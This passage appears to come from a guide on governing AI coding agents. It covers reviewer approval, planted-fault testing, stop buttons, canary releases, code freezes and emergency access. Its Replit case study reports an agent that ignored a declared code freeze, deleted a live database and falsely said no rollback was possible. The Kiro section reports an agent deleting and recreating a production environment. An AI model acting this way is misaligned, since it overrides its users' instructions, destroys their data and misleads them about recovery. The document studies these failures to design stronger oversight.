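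Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the companies' before-and-after reports, but the trial measured risk scores, not incidents. A lower score may mean that the author made the change safer, or only that it now looks more like past changes that were safe. The trial also introduced the reviewer and the warning together, so it can't separate their effects. Reviewers spent just 1 percent more time reading, which suggests that much of the effect may have come from the warning prompting authors to reconsider their changes. The trial covered changes in general, not only those written by agents.

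Engineers complained that the recommended reviewer often didn't know the code, so Meta built a new recommender that gives more weight to recent work on the same files and with the same author. In a second trial, on 5,372 changes, the reviewers it chose wrote 9.9 percent more comments and accepted 7.8 percent more changes than those the old recommender chose. The share of changes that ended below the threshold did not differ measurably between the two.

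At the shop, the riskiest 5 percent would be 15 changes a week. A second 30-minute review of each would take 7.5 hours, an eighth of the reviewers' time. A second review of all 120 changes would take another 60 hours, which the shop doesn't have.

### Who may approve, and how many

Like a risk owner, an approver needs authority, knowledge and time, and seniority is a poor substitute for any of them. A senior developer who last worked on the login code three years ago may be a worse choice than a less experienced colleague who repaired it last month. Meta's second trial at least suggests that people get more involved when their knowledge is recent.

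One good reviewer is enough for most of the 120 changes. Two make sense for login and payment code if they review it separately. If each misses 30 percent of serious faults and their misses are unrelated, 9 percent get past both. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and relaxes, close to 30 percent could get past both. The shop can hide each verdict until both have decided, and ask one reviewer to look for ways an attacker could break in and the other for ways customers could be locked out.

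When an agent writes a change, approval from the developer who instructed it shouldn't count towards the number of approvals required. GitHub applies this rule to pull requests that its Copilot agent creates. The person who asked Copilot for the change can approve it, but if the repository requires approvals, somebody else must approve it too. This preserves separation of duties by treating whoever instructed the agent as an author. It also helps to catch errors, because developers are likely to overlook mistakes that began with their own instructions. If a team's other agents open pull requests under their own accounts, the team should check that its settings apply the same rule to the person who instructed the agent.

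The requester still has to read the change before anyone else does. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 24 percent of respondents said that at least half the time they met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change. When respondents chose their two most helpful strategies from a list, they picked self-review before submission most often. This result shows what reviewers prefer, not how many faults self-review prevents, but self-review does give the work to the person who knows what the change was for.

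### What the reviewer should see first

GitHub's guide recommends letting Copilot review a change first, so that the author can fix mechanical errors before a person reviews it. This saves reviewers work, but if they then see a summary that describes the change as safe, they may look only for reasons to agree.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to keep people from following an AI's wrong advice. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. In some versions, they had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often in these versions than when they saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they still sometimes followed it. The most effective designs were also the ones participants disliked most.

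The shop can have both benefits if it separates the agent's findings from its verdict. The agent reviews the code first, and the author fixes the problems it finds. The human reviewer then reads the specification, the author's explanation of the purpose and the changed code, and records a provisional decision. The system shows the agent's verdict and any remaining warnings only after that. If the verdict differs from the provisional decision, the reviewer looks again.

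A long change can be hard to follow if reviewers read it before seeing a summary. Newman and colleagues asked developers how they used AI in reviews, and 79 percent said they used it to understand a change. The shop could therefore have reviewers read the change first only for login, payment and order code, and let them start with the summary for less risky changes. If a risky change is too long to understand without a summary, its author should split it.

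### The reports about sign-off at Amazon

An organisation might prefer a simpler rule that a senior engineer must sign off every change made with AI. Amazon seemed to have adopted such a rule in March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, based on Financial Times reporting, stated that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

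Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The dispute also covers the meeting about the outages. Rogelberg (2026) relays the Financial Times' description of a mandatory "deep dive", while Amazon told Fortune that it was a routine weekly review. The newspaper saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting, according to Fortune (2026). The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

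The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* may explain part of the contradiction. It cites reports that engineers working on the affected systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated checks. Amazon could have tightened approval for important systems without singling out AI-assisted work, which would fit both its denial and some of the reporting. The public evidence doesn't establish what the internal rule was, so the Amazon case doesn't prove that senior sign-off is necessary or that it works.

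The rule as first reported would suit the shop badly. If agents write 240 of the 300 changes and three of the twelve reviewers are senior, each senior reviewer would spend 40 hours a week just signing off changes. The rule would also miss cases like the one Amazon acknowledges, in which a person took a wrong action because they trusted a tool's advice. The shop's existing practice of sorting changes by what they could damage suits it better.

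### The case for a person approving every change

Any rule that sorts changes by risk will sometimes misclassify them, as Vercel's classifier did with some security changes. A person who reads every change may still catch a dangerous one that was labelled harmless. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request for reasons of security and responsibility.

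Review also spreads knowledge. A developer who reads colleagues' changes every day learns how the ordering system fits together and can repair it when it fails. One of Newman's interviewees, who had built his own review agent, was reluctant to let it run unattended because review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Junior developers learn from comments on their work. Reviewers may also need to read easy changes to learn what normal code looks like, so that they can recognise something odd in a difficult change.

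These benefits depend on people reading the changes, and requiring approval doesn't ensure that they do. At the company He and colleagues studied, people gave far more approvals but wrote no more comments. Mentoring can decline even when people still do the reviewing. Of Newman's respondents, 62 percent said that reviews felt less like mentoring than before, and 19 percent disagreed. Respondents were split, 43 percent to 38, on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the code.

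The reply works only if the shop uses the time it saves to keep its developers familiar with their software. Each reviewer could spend half an hour a week reading delegated changes outside their usual area, which would take six hours across the team and could also serve as the audit. Junior developers could explain a change aloud to an experienced colleague. If the shop instead fills the saved hours with more releases, its developers will gradually understand their own software less well, as the defenders of universal review warn.

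Some organisations also have enough reviewer time for a person to review every change. The shop could review all 300 changes properly if its twelve reviewers spent 12.5 hours each, or if it had 30 reviewers with five hours each. A team that makes 20 changes a week to software for medical pumps has little reason to delegate approval of any of them.

### Signs that approval has become empty

At Salesforce, the volume of code rose by about 30 percent and many pull requests grew beyond 1,000 lines, but the time reviewers spent on the largest ones levelled off or fell. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati concluded that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with these changes. They wrote it to introduce the company's own review tool and gave no detailed figures, but any organisation can check its records for the same pattern.

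| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Review time no longer rises with the size of a change | Large changes repeat one simple edit |
| Approvals increase but written comments don't | Authors and tools fix more before review |
| A reviewer almost never refuses | Authors withdraw weak changes after a comment |
| Approvals arrive in bursts, minutes apart | The reviewer read the changes earlier |
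| The approver can't describe a change the next day | The change was trivial |

Meta's first trial is an example of the third explanation, because authors abandoned more code changes while the number of formal rejections didn't measurably differ. Every sign has an innocent explanation, so the shop should use the signs to decide where to look and then test whether its reviewers find faults.

### Testing reviewers with planted faults

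Airport security services test their screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. The shop can test its reviewers similarly by putting faults from past incidents, or from the probe set it keeps for its checking agent, into realistic pull requests. One might let a customer reset someone else's password. Another might pass every test but refund a late payment when the shop's policy is to reopen the order. This second fault would help show whether the reviewer read the specification.

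Reviewers should know that the shop tests them by planting faulty changes among the approval requests, but not which requests are tests. An ordinary program must block every planted change from merging, whatever the reviewer decides. The head of security should keep the list of planted changes, and the shop should reveal each fault soon after the decision, so that the reviewer can learn from it and nobody builds on the code.

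Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults in three months. That is a catch rate of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 88 percent. This result is enough to show that approval isn't a reliable barrier on its own, but 20 faults are far too few to rank individual reviewers. At 30 minutes per planted fault, the test takes ten hours of review time. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully, so a short test may overstate their usual catch rate. Testing all year would avoid this, and the extra care would then be a benefit.

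The same method can measure automation bias. For a random half of the planted faults, the reviewer first sees an agent's assessment that wrongly calls the change safe, and for the other half the reviewer sees no assessment. If reviewers miss 9 of 20 faults with the false assessment and 3 of 20 without it, the agent's opinion is probably making them less careful, although a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time if the assessments had no effect. The shop should explain in advance that some assessments will be wrong, because reviewers who find out later may stop trusting accurate warnings.

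A poor result is a reason to examine the working conditions before blaming the reviewer. The shop could halve the number of changes one reviewer receives, hide the agent's verdict, or split up large requests, then run the test again. If reviewers with enough time still miss most planted faults in login code, the shop needs another kind of check for that code, such as a specialist's review or a formal proof, and should hold back risky login changes until it has one.

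## Stopping an agent, a release or all delegated approval

Both human reviewers and approving agents miss faults, so the organization must be able to stop a change even after it is approved. It must also be able to halt the agent making changes and suspend the rule that lets another agent approve them.

### Three powers to stop

Each of these powers has a different effect, so using one may not be enough. If the shop halts the agent that wrote a faulty login change, the change stays on the servers. A rollback takes it off the servers but leaves it in the shared code, so the next deployment brings it back unless somebody also reverts the merge. Even after the revert, the approving agent could approve a similar change if its delegation rule is still in force.

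In the hypothetical arrangement for the shop below, a monitor is an ordinary program that tracks measurements such as failed payments and acts when they cross a limit.

| | Halting a running agent | Halting or rolling back a deployment | Withdrawing a delegation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop | Anyone, including another agent or a monitor | Anyone may pause it; a monitor or the engineer on call may roll it back | Anyone may suspend the rule; only its risk owner may end it for good |
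| Trigger | The agent tries to reach systems outside its task, deletes records in bulk or exceeds its budget | The new version fails more often than the old one, or customers report harm | Flaws in the audit sample, an approval outside the scope, or a new model |
| Speed | Seconds | Minutes | Before the next approval |
| Who may restart | The risk owner for the systems the agent can change | Every risk owner who had to accept the change | The risk owner who signed the rule |

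An agent can send many commands in a minute, so halting it must take only seconds. Audits may take weeks to build up evidence against a delegation rule, but a suspension of the rule should take effect immediately. The suspension should also cancel approvals that haven't yet led to a merge, and the risk owner should receive a list of recent changes for people to recheck.

The shop also needs a switch that suspends all delegation rules at once. It would use the switch if an attacker had corrupted the model behind its approving agents, and Ghanem bases his argument for a human power to halt on this case. The twelve reviewers don't have the 45 hours a week that the 180 delegated changes would need, so while the rules are suspended, most of these changes should wait and the writing agents should open fewer new ones.

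### The Replit deletion of July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when people hold back some or all software changes. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one instruction from the chat: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

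On the ninth day, after some database queries had returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin hadn't realised that the app used a single database for both development and live data. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but it generated that explanation in response to Lemkin's questions, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

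The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that no rollback was possible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin found that the rollback worked, as he wrote in a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he had to start the rollback himself. The Stack quotes Replit documentation describing a rollback that covers database changes.

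Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced on 20 July that the company was separating development databases from live ones. According to Replit (2025), by 1 August the agent had access to the company's documentation and users could see the two kinds of database displayed more clearly. Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025) lists the release of a plan mode, which Masad had promised so that users could discuss work with the agent without risking their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database and the published app uses the live one.

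SaaStr doubts that a planning mode can enforce a freeze, and says there was no way to enforce one on the platform at the time. These accounts come from the customer and the vendor, not from an independent investigation, but they agree on the main facts.

### Why a stop must act through permissions

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. A model usually follows such instructions, but nothing forces it to. Permissions are different because the database or repository enforces them, rejecting any command they don't allow. If the agent had lacked permission to write to the live database, it couldn't have deleted the records, even if it had ignored all eleven warnings.

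The shop's stop button should therefore start an ordinary program that does the following:

1. It cancels the agent's credentials for the repository, the servers and the databases.
2. It ends the agent's process and any other agents that it started.
3. It removes the agent's unfinished jobs from the pipeline.
4. It saves the logs and alerts the risk owner.

Cancelling the agent's credentials comes first, so that any copy still running can do little harm. Each agent needs its own credentials. Cancelling an account shared with a developer would lock the developer out too, which might make staff hesitate to stop the agent. An agent may start the stop program but must not be able to edit it or switch it off.

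A sudden stop can leave work half finished. For example, the agent may have marked an order as refunded but not yet sent the money. Databases can reduce this risk by grouping related edits into a transaction, so either all take effect or none do. The shop's database transaction can't include a payment made by an outside bank, so staff would still have to check payments that were under way.

Limits on the agent's own access don't apply to the software it writes. An agent that can only reach a development database can still write a faulty program that deletes live records once the shop deploys it.

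### How much harm a canary release prevents

A canary release limits that harm. In a simple model, the number of failures is:

failed requests = requests per hour × hours × share of traffic exposed × share of exposed requests that fail

Suppose customers' browsers and phones send the shop 100,000 requests an hour, and a faulty release breaks 10 percent of those it handles (invented figures). The shop could expose 5 percent of traffic and have a monitor stop the release after 12 minutes, or it could expose everyone and take an hour to react:

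with the canary: 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 100

without it: 100,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.10 = 10,000

The release with a canary causes a hundredth as many failures as the release without one. Lower exposure reduces failures by a factor of 20, and the faster stop reduces them by a further factor of 5. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how the company tests new versions, assumes that detection and rollback take about the same time with or without a canary. On that assumption, the canary reduces failures only by a factor of 20.

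The monitor should compare the new version with the old one over the same period. In the shop's example, the fault raises the overall failure rate by only half a percentage point, which is easy to overlook. But 100 of the 1,000 requests that reach the new version in 12 minutes fail. If the old version fails once in 1,000 requests, the difference is clear.

Rare faults are much harder to catch this way. Suppose the shop receives 20 late payments a day. A canary with 5 percent of traffic would receive one of them a day on average, so a 12-minute test would almost certainly miss a mistake in how the "expired" status handles late payments. A program that wrongly lets a stranger log in may not record any failure.

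Google also strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping tests make it harder to tell which release caused a problem. The shop would need 60 hours a week to give each of 300 changes its own 12-minute test. Releasing five changes at a time would cut this to 12 hours, but when a release failed, somebody would have to find out which of the five changes caused the failure.

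### Anyone may stop, but only the risk owner may resume

If everyone is exposed to the fault in the example, about 167 requests fail every minute. Half an hour spent looking for someone with the authority to act would add another 5,000 failed requests. A mistaken stop usually causes only a delay. This difference is the main reason to let any employee, agent or monitor stop a release without asking first.

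Resuming a release means accepting its risk again after a warning that something may be wrong. The evidence that made the change eligible may no longer hold. The decision therefore belongs to whoever had to accept the risk originally. If the heads of Orders and Payments both had to accept it, both must agree to resume. A developer under pressure to finish, or the agent that wrote the change, shouldn't be able to dismiss the warning.

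This is an argument from the costs of each mistake, not from a trial of different rules, and some cases strain it.

Stopping a release isn't always safe. Rolling back a release that repaired a security hole reopens the hole. Rolling back the "expired" status would strand the orders already marked with it, so turning off its feature flag may be safer. Before each release, its author should therefore prepare and test a way to stop it. People without specialist knowledge can pause the rollout, and the engineer on call can choose between rolling back and turning off the flag.

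If the risk owner is also asleep, the shop can return customers to the previous version without resuming the release. A new page colour, for example, can wait until morning. If the stop itself is hurting customers, for example because it has closed the checkout and no working version exists, the shop needs a deputy who can decide at night. Urgent repairs follow the exception procedure.

An attacker who manipulates an agent that can stop releases might use it to block a security fix. The shop can limit this risk by alerting a person every time an agent stops something. If an agent or monitor repeatedly raises false alarms, the risk owner can withdraw its power to stop. She should record that decision because it removes a safeguard.

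Requiring the risk owner to handle every restart herself would be excessive for small changes. In the delegation rule for page colours, she could allow the engineer on call to restart a release once, after confirming that the monitor's measurement was wrong. The engineer would still be acting on her authority, and neither the author nor an agent could approve the restart.

### The cost of false alarms

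A monitor that watches more measurements will catch more kinds of fault, but it will also stop more good releases. Suppose the shop makes 60 releases a week, two of them faulty, and each measurement has a 1 percent chance of wrongly stopping a good release. If the measurements are independent, the results are:

| Measurements watched | Chance of stopping a good release | False alarms among 58 good releases |
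|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.8 |
| 12 | 11.4% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 10.6 |

If the monitor caught both faults, about two in five alarms would be real with five measurements, but only about one in six with 20. If each false alarm takes an hour to investigate, using 20 measurements instead of five would add nearly eight hours of work a week.

Losing operators' trust can be worse than losing time. Google warns that operators may ignore or disable a canary process that gives unreliable results. It recommends choosing the few measurements, perhaps no more than a dozen, that best reflect problems users notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good candidates, while higher processor use is a weaker one because users may not notice it.

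The limits should also depend on what the release could damage. The shop can tolerate several false alarms for each real one when login or payment code changes, but it can wait for stronger evidence when only page colours change. Setting the limits in advance, as Vercel did for its trial, makes them harder to dismiss once a release is in trouble.

### Error budgets

A monitor on a single release won't notice when many small faults add up. An error budget can. It sets how many failures a service may have over a period before the team must change what it is doing. Google's *Embracing Risk* defines availability as the share of requests that succeed, so the budget is:

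error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of requests

A service with a target of 99.9 percent successful requests has an error budget of 1,000 failures per million requests. In an example from Real Python, a service with 420 failures has used 42 percent of that budget.

At 100,000 requests an hour, the shop handles 67.2 million requests in four weeks, so its budget would be 67,200 failures. The faulty release would use about 15 percent of that budget if everyone were exposed for an hour, and 0.15 percent with the canary.

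Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* halts changes and releases when a service has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, except for those that fix the most urgent problems or security issues. The policy gives teams permission to work on reliability instead of new features and isn't meant as a punishment. Roth (2015) wrote that most outages in Google's services come from deploying a change, so halting releases is a sensible response.

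The halt need not be automatic. Google Cloud describes an outage that used 70 percent of a 30-day budget before a rollback ended it. The policy deliberately favours continued development, so it requires no further action if reliability engineers judge that kind of problem to be rare or adequately fixed, even though the budget is exhausted. The shop could similarly require the risk owners to decide what happens when a budget is exhausted, and suspend delegated approval until they do.

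An error budget counts every failed request equally, so a missing picture counts as much as a failed payment. It also counts an intruder's login as a successful request. The shop can't rely on the budget to detect break-ins or wrong refunds and should keep separate triggers for those.

### Code freezes and Meta's study

A shop may also want to hold back changes before anything has gone wrong, for instance during its biggest sale of the year. But Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep working during a complete release freeze, changes pile up and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterwards. Agents make this worse because they don't slow down unless someone tells them to or limits them. During a two-week freeze, the shop's developers and agents would open 600 pull requests.

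Meta tried letting low-risk changes through during code freezes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) says the company had earlier asked an expert in each area to list the most important parts of the code. During a freeze, its tools either blocked changes to those parts or required the author to give a reason and sometimes get approval. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, Meta's worked through the system that merges code.

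The researchers then built statistical models that estimate risk from records of past outages. They tested the models on historical data, holding back 27.3 percent of changes each time.

| How Meta chose the changes to hold back | Share of outages whose cause it would have held back |
|---|---|
| Experts' lists of important code | 38% |
| Risk of the files a change edits | 56% |
| Risk of the change as a whole | 61% |

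Meta used the file model during a three-day freeze in July 2023. The tools initially held back 26 percent of changes. Authors released about a third of these themselves by giving a reason Meta had approved in advance. They escalated another 1 percent of all changes for a decision, and about a quarter of those requests succeeded. About 17 percent of changes ultimately had to wait. Mockus and colleagues report no major outages, despite record traffic.

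The following winter freeze used the model for whole changes, and the tools held back only 16 percent of changes. Compared with the previous winter, 42 percent more changes merged and outages fell by 52 percent, so outages per merged change fell by about two thirds.

Better selection probably doesn't explain the whole fall. In the historical test, the experts' lists let through the causes of 62 percent of outages and the best model let through 39 percent, which is only a little over a third less. Authors may have made their changes safer when they saw a warning, or Meta may have improved in other ways between the two winters. The study has no control group and covers only Meta, at a time before agents wrote much of its code.

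At Meta, authors released many held changes themselves, which departs from a strict rule that only the risk owner may resume. They could release them only for reasons approved in advance, a limit similar to the one on the on-call engineer's power to restart page colours. The study doesn't report how often these changes caused outages, which would be the best test of whether such exceptions are safe.

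If the shop's freeze delayed 17 percent of changes, as Meta's did in July, 102 pull requests would be waiting after two weeks instead of 600. The shop could let ordinary page changes continue and block anything that affects login, prices or payments.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores the program, but not everything the program has done.

| What the faulty release did | What remains after a rollback | What the shop can prepare |
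|---|---|---|
| Deleted customer records | The records are still missing | Hide records for 30 days before deleting them; keep backups that no agent can delete |
| Told customers that their orders had expired | Customers have read the message | Hold bulk messages for ten minutes; have a person ready to send a correction |
| Sent refunds to the wrong customers | The money has left the shop | Limit the number and total value of automatic refunds per hour |
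| Let a stranger read customers' addresses | The stranger may have a copy | Limit how many records one account can read; plan how to warn customers |

Restoring a backup can also destroy good data. If at 15:00 the shop restores its whole database to its 14:00 state, it loses an hour of genuine orders. It's often better to restore the backup into a separate database and copy back only the missing records.

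Like a canary release, the limits on messages and refunds reduce the harm a fault can do before somebody notices it. They also delay legitimate work. A ten-minute wait is fine for a newsletter but not for a customer's login code.

### Rehearsing a stop

Lemkin believed the agent's report that his data was gone. After the incident, SaaStr advised verifying recovery procedures without relying on information from an AI system. To do this, the shop can restore the previous night's backup into a separate database once a month and have a person compare the number of orders in it with the sales records.

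To rehearse stopping an agent, the shop can have one add a numbered line to a file every second in a copy of the live system. Someone from customer support then presses the stop button. If 90 more lines appear, the stop took a minute and a half and the shop needs to find out why. Choosing someone from support also tests whether the "anyone may stop" rule works in practice.

To test whether a deployment can be stopped, engineers can release a version that deliberately fails one in ten requests, limit it to test traffic, and time how long the monitor takes to detect the failures and how long the rollback takes. To test whether a delegation rule can be stopped, the head of product can suspend it for an afternoon while a colleague checks that the agent approves nothing and that its pending approvals no longer allow a merge.

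The rehearsal should include the restart. An engineer can try to resume the release without permission, which the pipeline should block, and then ask for permission on a day when the head of product is away. If nobody can reach her deputy either, the shop should name another deputy, because staff will be tempted to work around the stop if this happens during a real incident.

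## Handling exceptions and emergencies

Stopping a faulty release doesn't repair it, and some repairs can't wait for the people who would normally approve them. Other changes get stuck because no rule covers them or because they fail a check. The shop needs a procedure for each of three cases:

- An agent meets a change that its delegation rule doesn't cover.
- Someone asks for a waiver, which is permission to go ahead although a check has failed.
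- An emergency fix can't wait for the normal path.

### Who decides, and by when

The deadlines below are invented.

| | Change outside the delegation rule | Waiver of a failed check | Emergency fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A page translated into Arabic, which reverses its layout | A photo page that fails the contrast test just before a sale | A repair for failing logins |
| Who decides | A human reviewer | The owner of the risk that the check guards against | That risk owner, then her deputy, then the executive on call |
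| Information needed | The change, and the part of the rule it doesn't fit | What the check protects, why it failed, what waiting would cost | The same in half a page, plus how to undo the fix |
| Deadline | Two working days | One working day | Ten minutes for each person |
| If nobody answers | The change waits and the agent takes another task | The failed check still blocks the change | The request moves to the next person, and only actions authorised in advance may go ahead |

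The agent shouldn't extend its rule for page colours by analogy to cover the Arabic page. The rule allows changes to wording and spacing, but the Arabic page also reverses the layout, which moves every button. A reviewer can approve this one page, but only the head of product may widen the rule to cover the next one.

Before anyone grants a waiver, they should find out whether the change or the check is at fault. If a contrast test misreads white text on a dark photograph, for example, someone should repair the test. A waiver is for cases where the check is right but the risk owner accepts the risk, perhaps because the page will be taken down after the weekend. The person who requests a waiver can't also grant it. Each waiver should cover one version of one change, expire on a set date, and name the person who will fix the problem.

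A situation is an emergency only if harm is happening or imminent and would grow before the normal process could finish. Missing a launch date doesn't qualify.

### Silence and the cost of waiting

A busy team should not let a request take effect just because nobody objected in time. The risk owner may have been asleep, in which case nobody has weighed or accepted the risk. The unanswered requests are also likely to be the harder ones, because easy ones get quick answers. Suppose the head of Orders answers 32 of 40 requests by the deadline (invented figures). The other eight would take effect unread, and there would be more of them in a busier week. A developer could also improve the chance of getting a request through by making it late on a Friday, when the risk owner is less likely to answer in time.

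Sometimes waiting does more harm than acting. If the shop is sending refunds to the wrong customers, every hour adds to the loss. Acting now is better than waiting when:

harm per hour × hours until someone answers > chance that the action makes things worse × harm if it does

Somebody still has to estimate the right-hand side, so this is a reason to reach a decision-maker sooner rather than do without one. The European Union's detailed rules under DORA require financial firms to plan for the absence of staff who keep their operations running. Amazon Web Services' guidance *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends an approval process that works outside business hours, with secondary approvers in case the primary ones are unavailable.

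AWS adds that requests should go up the management chain "until approved". Taken literally, this would let someone whose request was refused keep asking until a manager said yes. The shop should send only unanswered requests up the chain, and a refusal should stand unless the evidence changes.

A hospital whose software can't safely stay broken for an hour needs someone with authority awake at all times. The shop can probably manage with a deputy and an executive on call.

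### Break-glass access and emergency changes

An emergency change needs less approval beforehand than a normal one. Break-glass access lets someone bypass the usual permissions. An organization can often make an emergency change without break-glass access if the pipeline still works and the right people respond.

*Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes how Google limits break-glass access. In general, only the engineers responsible for keeping a service running should have it. They should test it regularly, and the company should monitor every use. Google also restricts one kind of break-glass access to rooms with extra physical security.

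AWS's guidance deals mainly with failures of the system staff use to log in. It recommends defining which failures count as emergencies and creating the emergency accounts before a failure occurs. These accounts mustn't depend on the system that might fail. At the shop, an engineer who could reach the servers only through the customer login system couldn't repair that system during an outage.

Emergency access should also expire. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* favours temporary credentials. It lists manually expanding a responder's permissions as a common mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that different people request, approve and use emergency accounts where possible. This is difficult when only one engineer is on call at night, but the deputy can approve the request by phone.

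Requiring a second person's approval helps only if that person can refuse. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager standing over their desk. They suggest letting the approver refer the decision to a security team afterwards.

Emergency access also requires later review. In one practice that Barrett and colleagues describe, a team goes through the past week's break-glass events at its weekly meeting, where colleagues can tell whether someone really needed the access. A log that records only that an engineer opened an emergency session doesn't show what the engineer did, so the organization should record individual commands where it can.

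DORA's rule on approving emergency changes afterwards covers temporary workarounds as well as patches. The shop could require this approval by noon on the next working day. If nobody has approved the change by then, it shouldn't become permanent by default. The risk owner or her deputy must decide whether to keep, replace or reverse it.

### What an agent may do in an emergency

An agent should not have break-glass (emergency override) access, because this access bypasses the permissions that every technical limit on the agent depends on. The agent may also misjudge the emergency. Replit's agent wrongly reported that rollback was impossible, and an attacker could fake an emergency to get an agent to open up access.

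An agent can react in seconds, even when everyone is asleep. The shop can use that speed by authorising specific emergency actions in advance, such as turning off a feature flag or rolling back the latest page design. Ghanem's levels of autonomy allow an agent to act within preset limits when time is short and the action is reversible.

The risk owner chooses an emergency command for the agent during working hours, after engineers have rehearsed it and shown how to undo it. The agent can run only that command, up to a set number of times, and must alert a person each time.

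A new permission granted during an emergency is much riskier. Nobody has tested what it allows the agent to do, and the agent can use it for more than the task the engineer intended. Withdrawing the permission later doesn't restore anything the agent deleted. If the agent needs more access than it has, it should prepare the fix for a person to carry out.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon and the press disagree about what caused an outage at AWS in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that cites four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

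According to the same report, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and the engineers didn't need the second approval that such changes normally required. The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the event affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It calls the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". The Standard reported that an AWS spokesperson told Reuters the event was brief, but Amazon's published statement doesn't include its duration.

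Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon says that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon has an interest in how people explain the outage because it sells Kiro and, according to Engadget, had set a goal for 80 percent of its developers to use it every week.

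The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since an overly broad permission made the deletion possible and the agent may still have chosen to delete. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done it, but an engineer might not have. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access, but that doesn't settle the dispute because peer review guards against mistakes by both people and agents.

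An engineer at the shop might open an emergency session and start an agent inside it, giving the agent emergency access that nobody had decided to grant. The shop should make agents use their own credentials even in an emergency, and block those credentials from emergency roles.

### What developers at Microsoft, GitHub and Pfizer want

For *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft in 2025 where AI should play the biggest role in their work and what it should not handle. They drew up 35 guidelines from 860 valid responses. In August and September 2026, they asked 258 other developers (217 at Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and 41 at the drug company Pfizer) whether each guideline was clear, whether it applied to their work, and whether they wanted to adopt it.

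The percentages leave out people who answered "unsure".

| Guideline | Applies to my work | Want to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit AI from changing production, critical infrastructure, security settings or access controls on its own | 91% | 86% |
| Prohibit AI from making emergency decisions or contacting stakeholders autonomously | 81% | 84% |
| Use AI for routine operations, with traceable explanations and signs of uncertainty | 96% | 97% |
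| Have AI ask for clarification instead of acting on missing context | 99% | 98% |

Only the 84 participants who worked on infrastructure and operations rated the first three guidelines, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 84 percent figure is roughly 75 to 90 percent. The guideline on emergencies also combines two prohibitions, so its rating doesn't measure support for each one separately.

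Some participants wanted agents to do more. One thought they should have their own identities and access to production, as long as a person remained in control. Another wanted how often agents ask clarifying questions to depend on the risk, because too many questions interrupt the work.

These are preferences, and the study didn't measure whether teams that follow the guidelines have fewer outages. Only 8.3 percent of the developers invited at Microsoft responded to the second survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to take part. Choudhuri and colleagues found no significant difference between the companies, but they could easily have missed one with only 41 people from Pfizer.

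The first guideline prohibits AI from making changes "on its own", and the survey didn't cover actions that a person had authorised in advance. A developer could support the guideline and still authorise an agent in advance to turn off a feature flag at night.

### Two in the morning, under two rules

At 01:40, customers start having trouble logging in to the shop. The agent finds that the table where the shop counts wrong passwords has grown so large that the login program times out waiting for it. By 02:00 the agent has written a fix that skips the count whenever the table is slow. Logins work again in the test system, but the fix fails one security test, which checks whether an account locks after ten wrong passwords. The engineer on call phones the head of security, who doesn't answer. At this time of night, 1,000 customers try to log in each hour and 400 fail (all figures in this case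 are invented).

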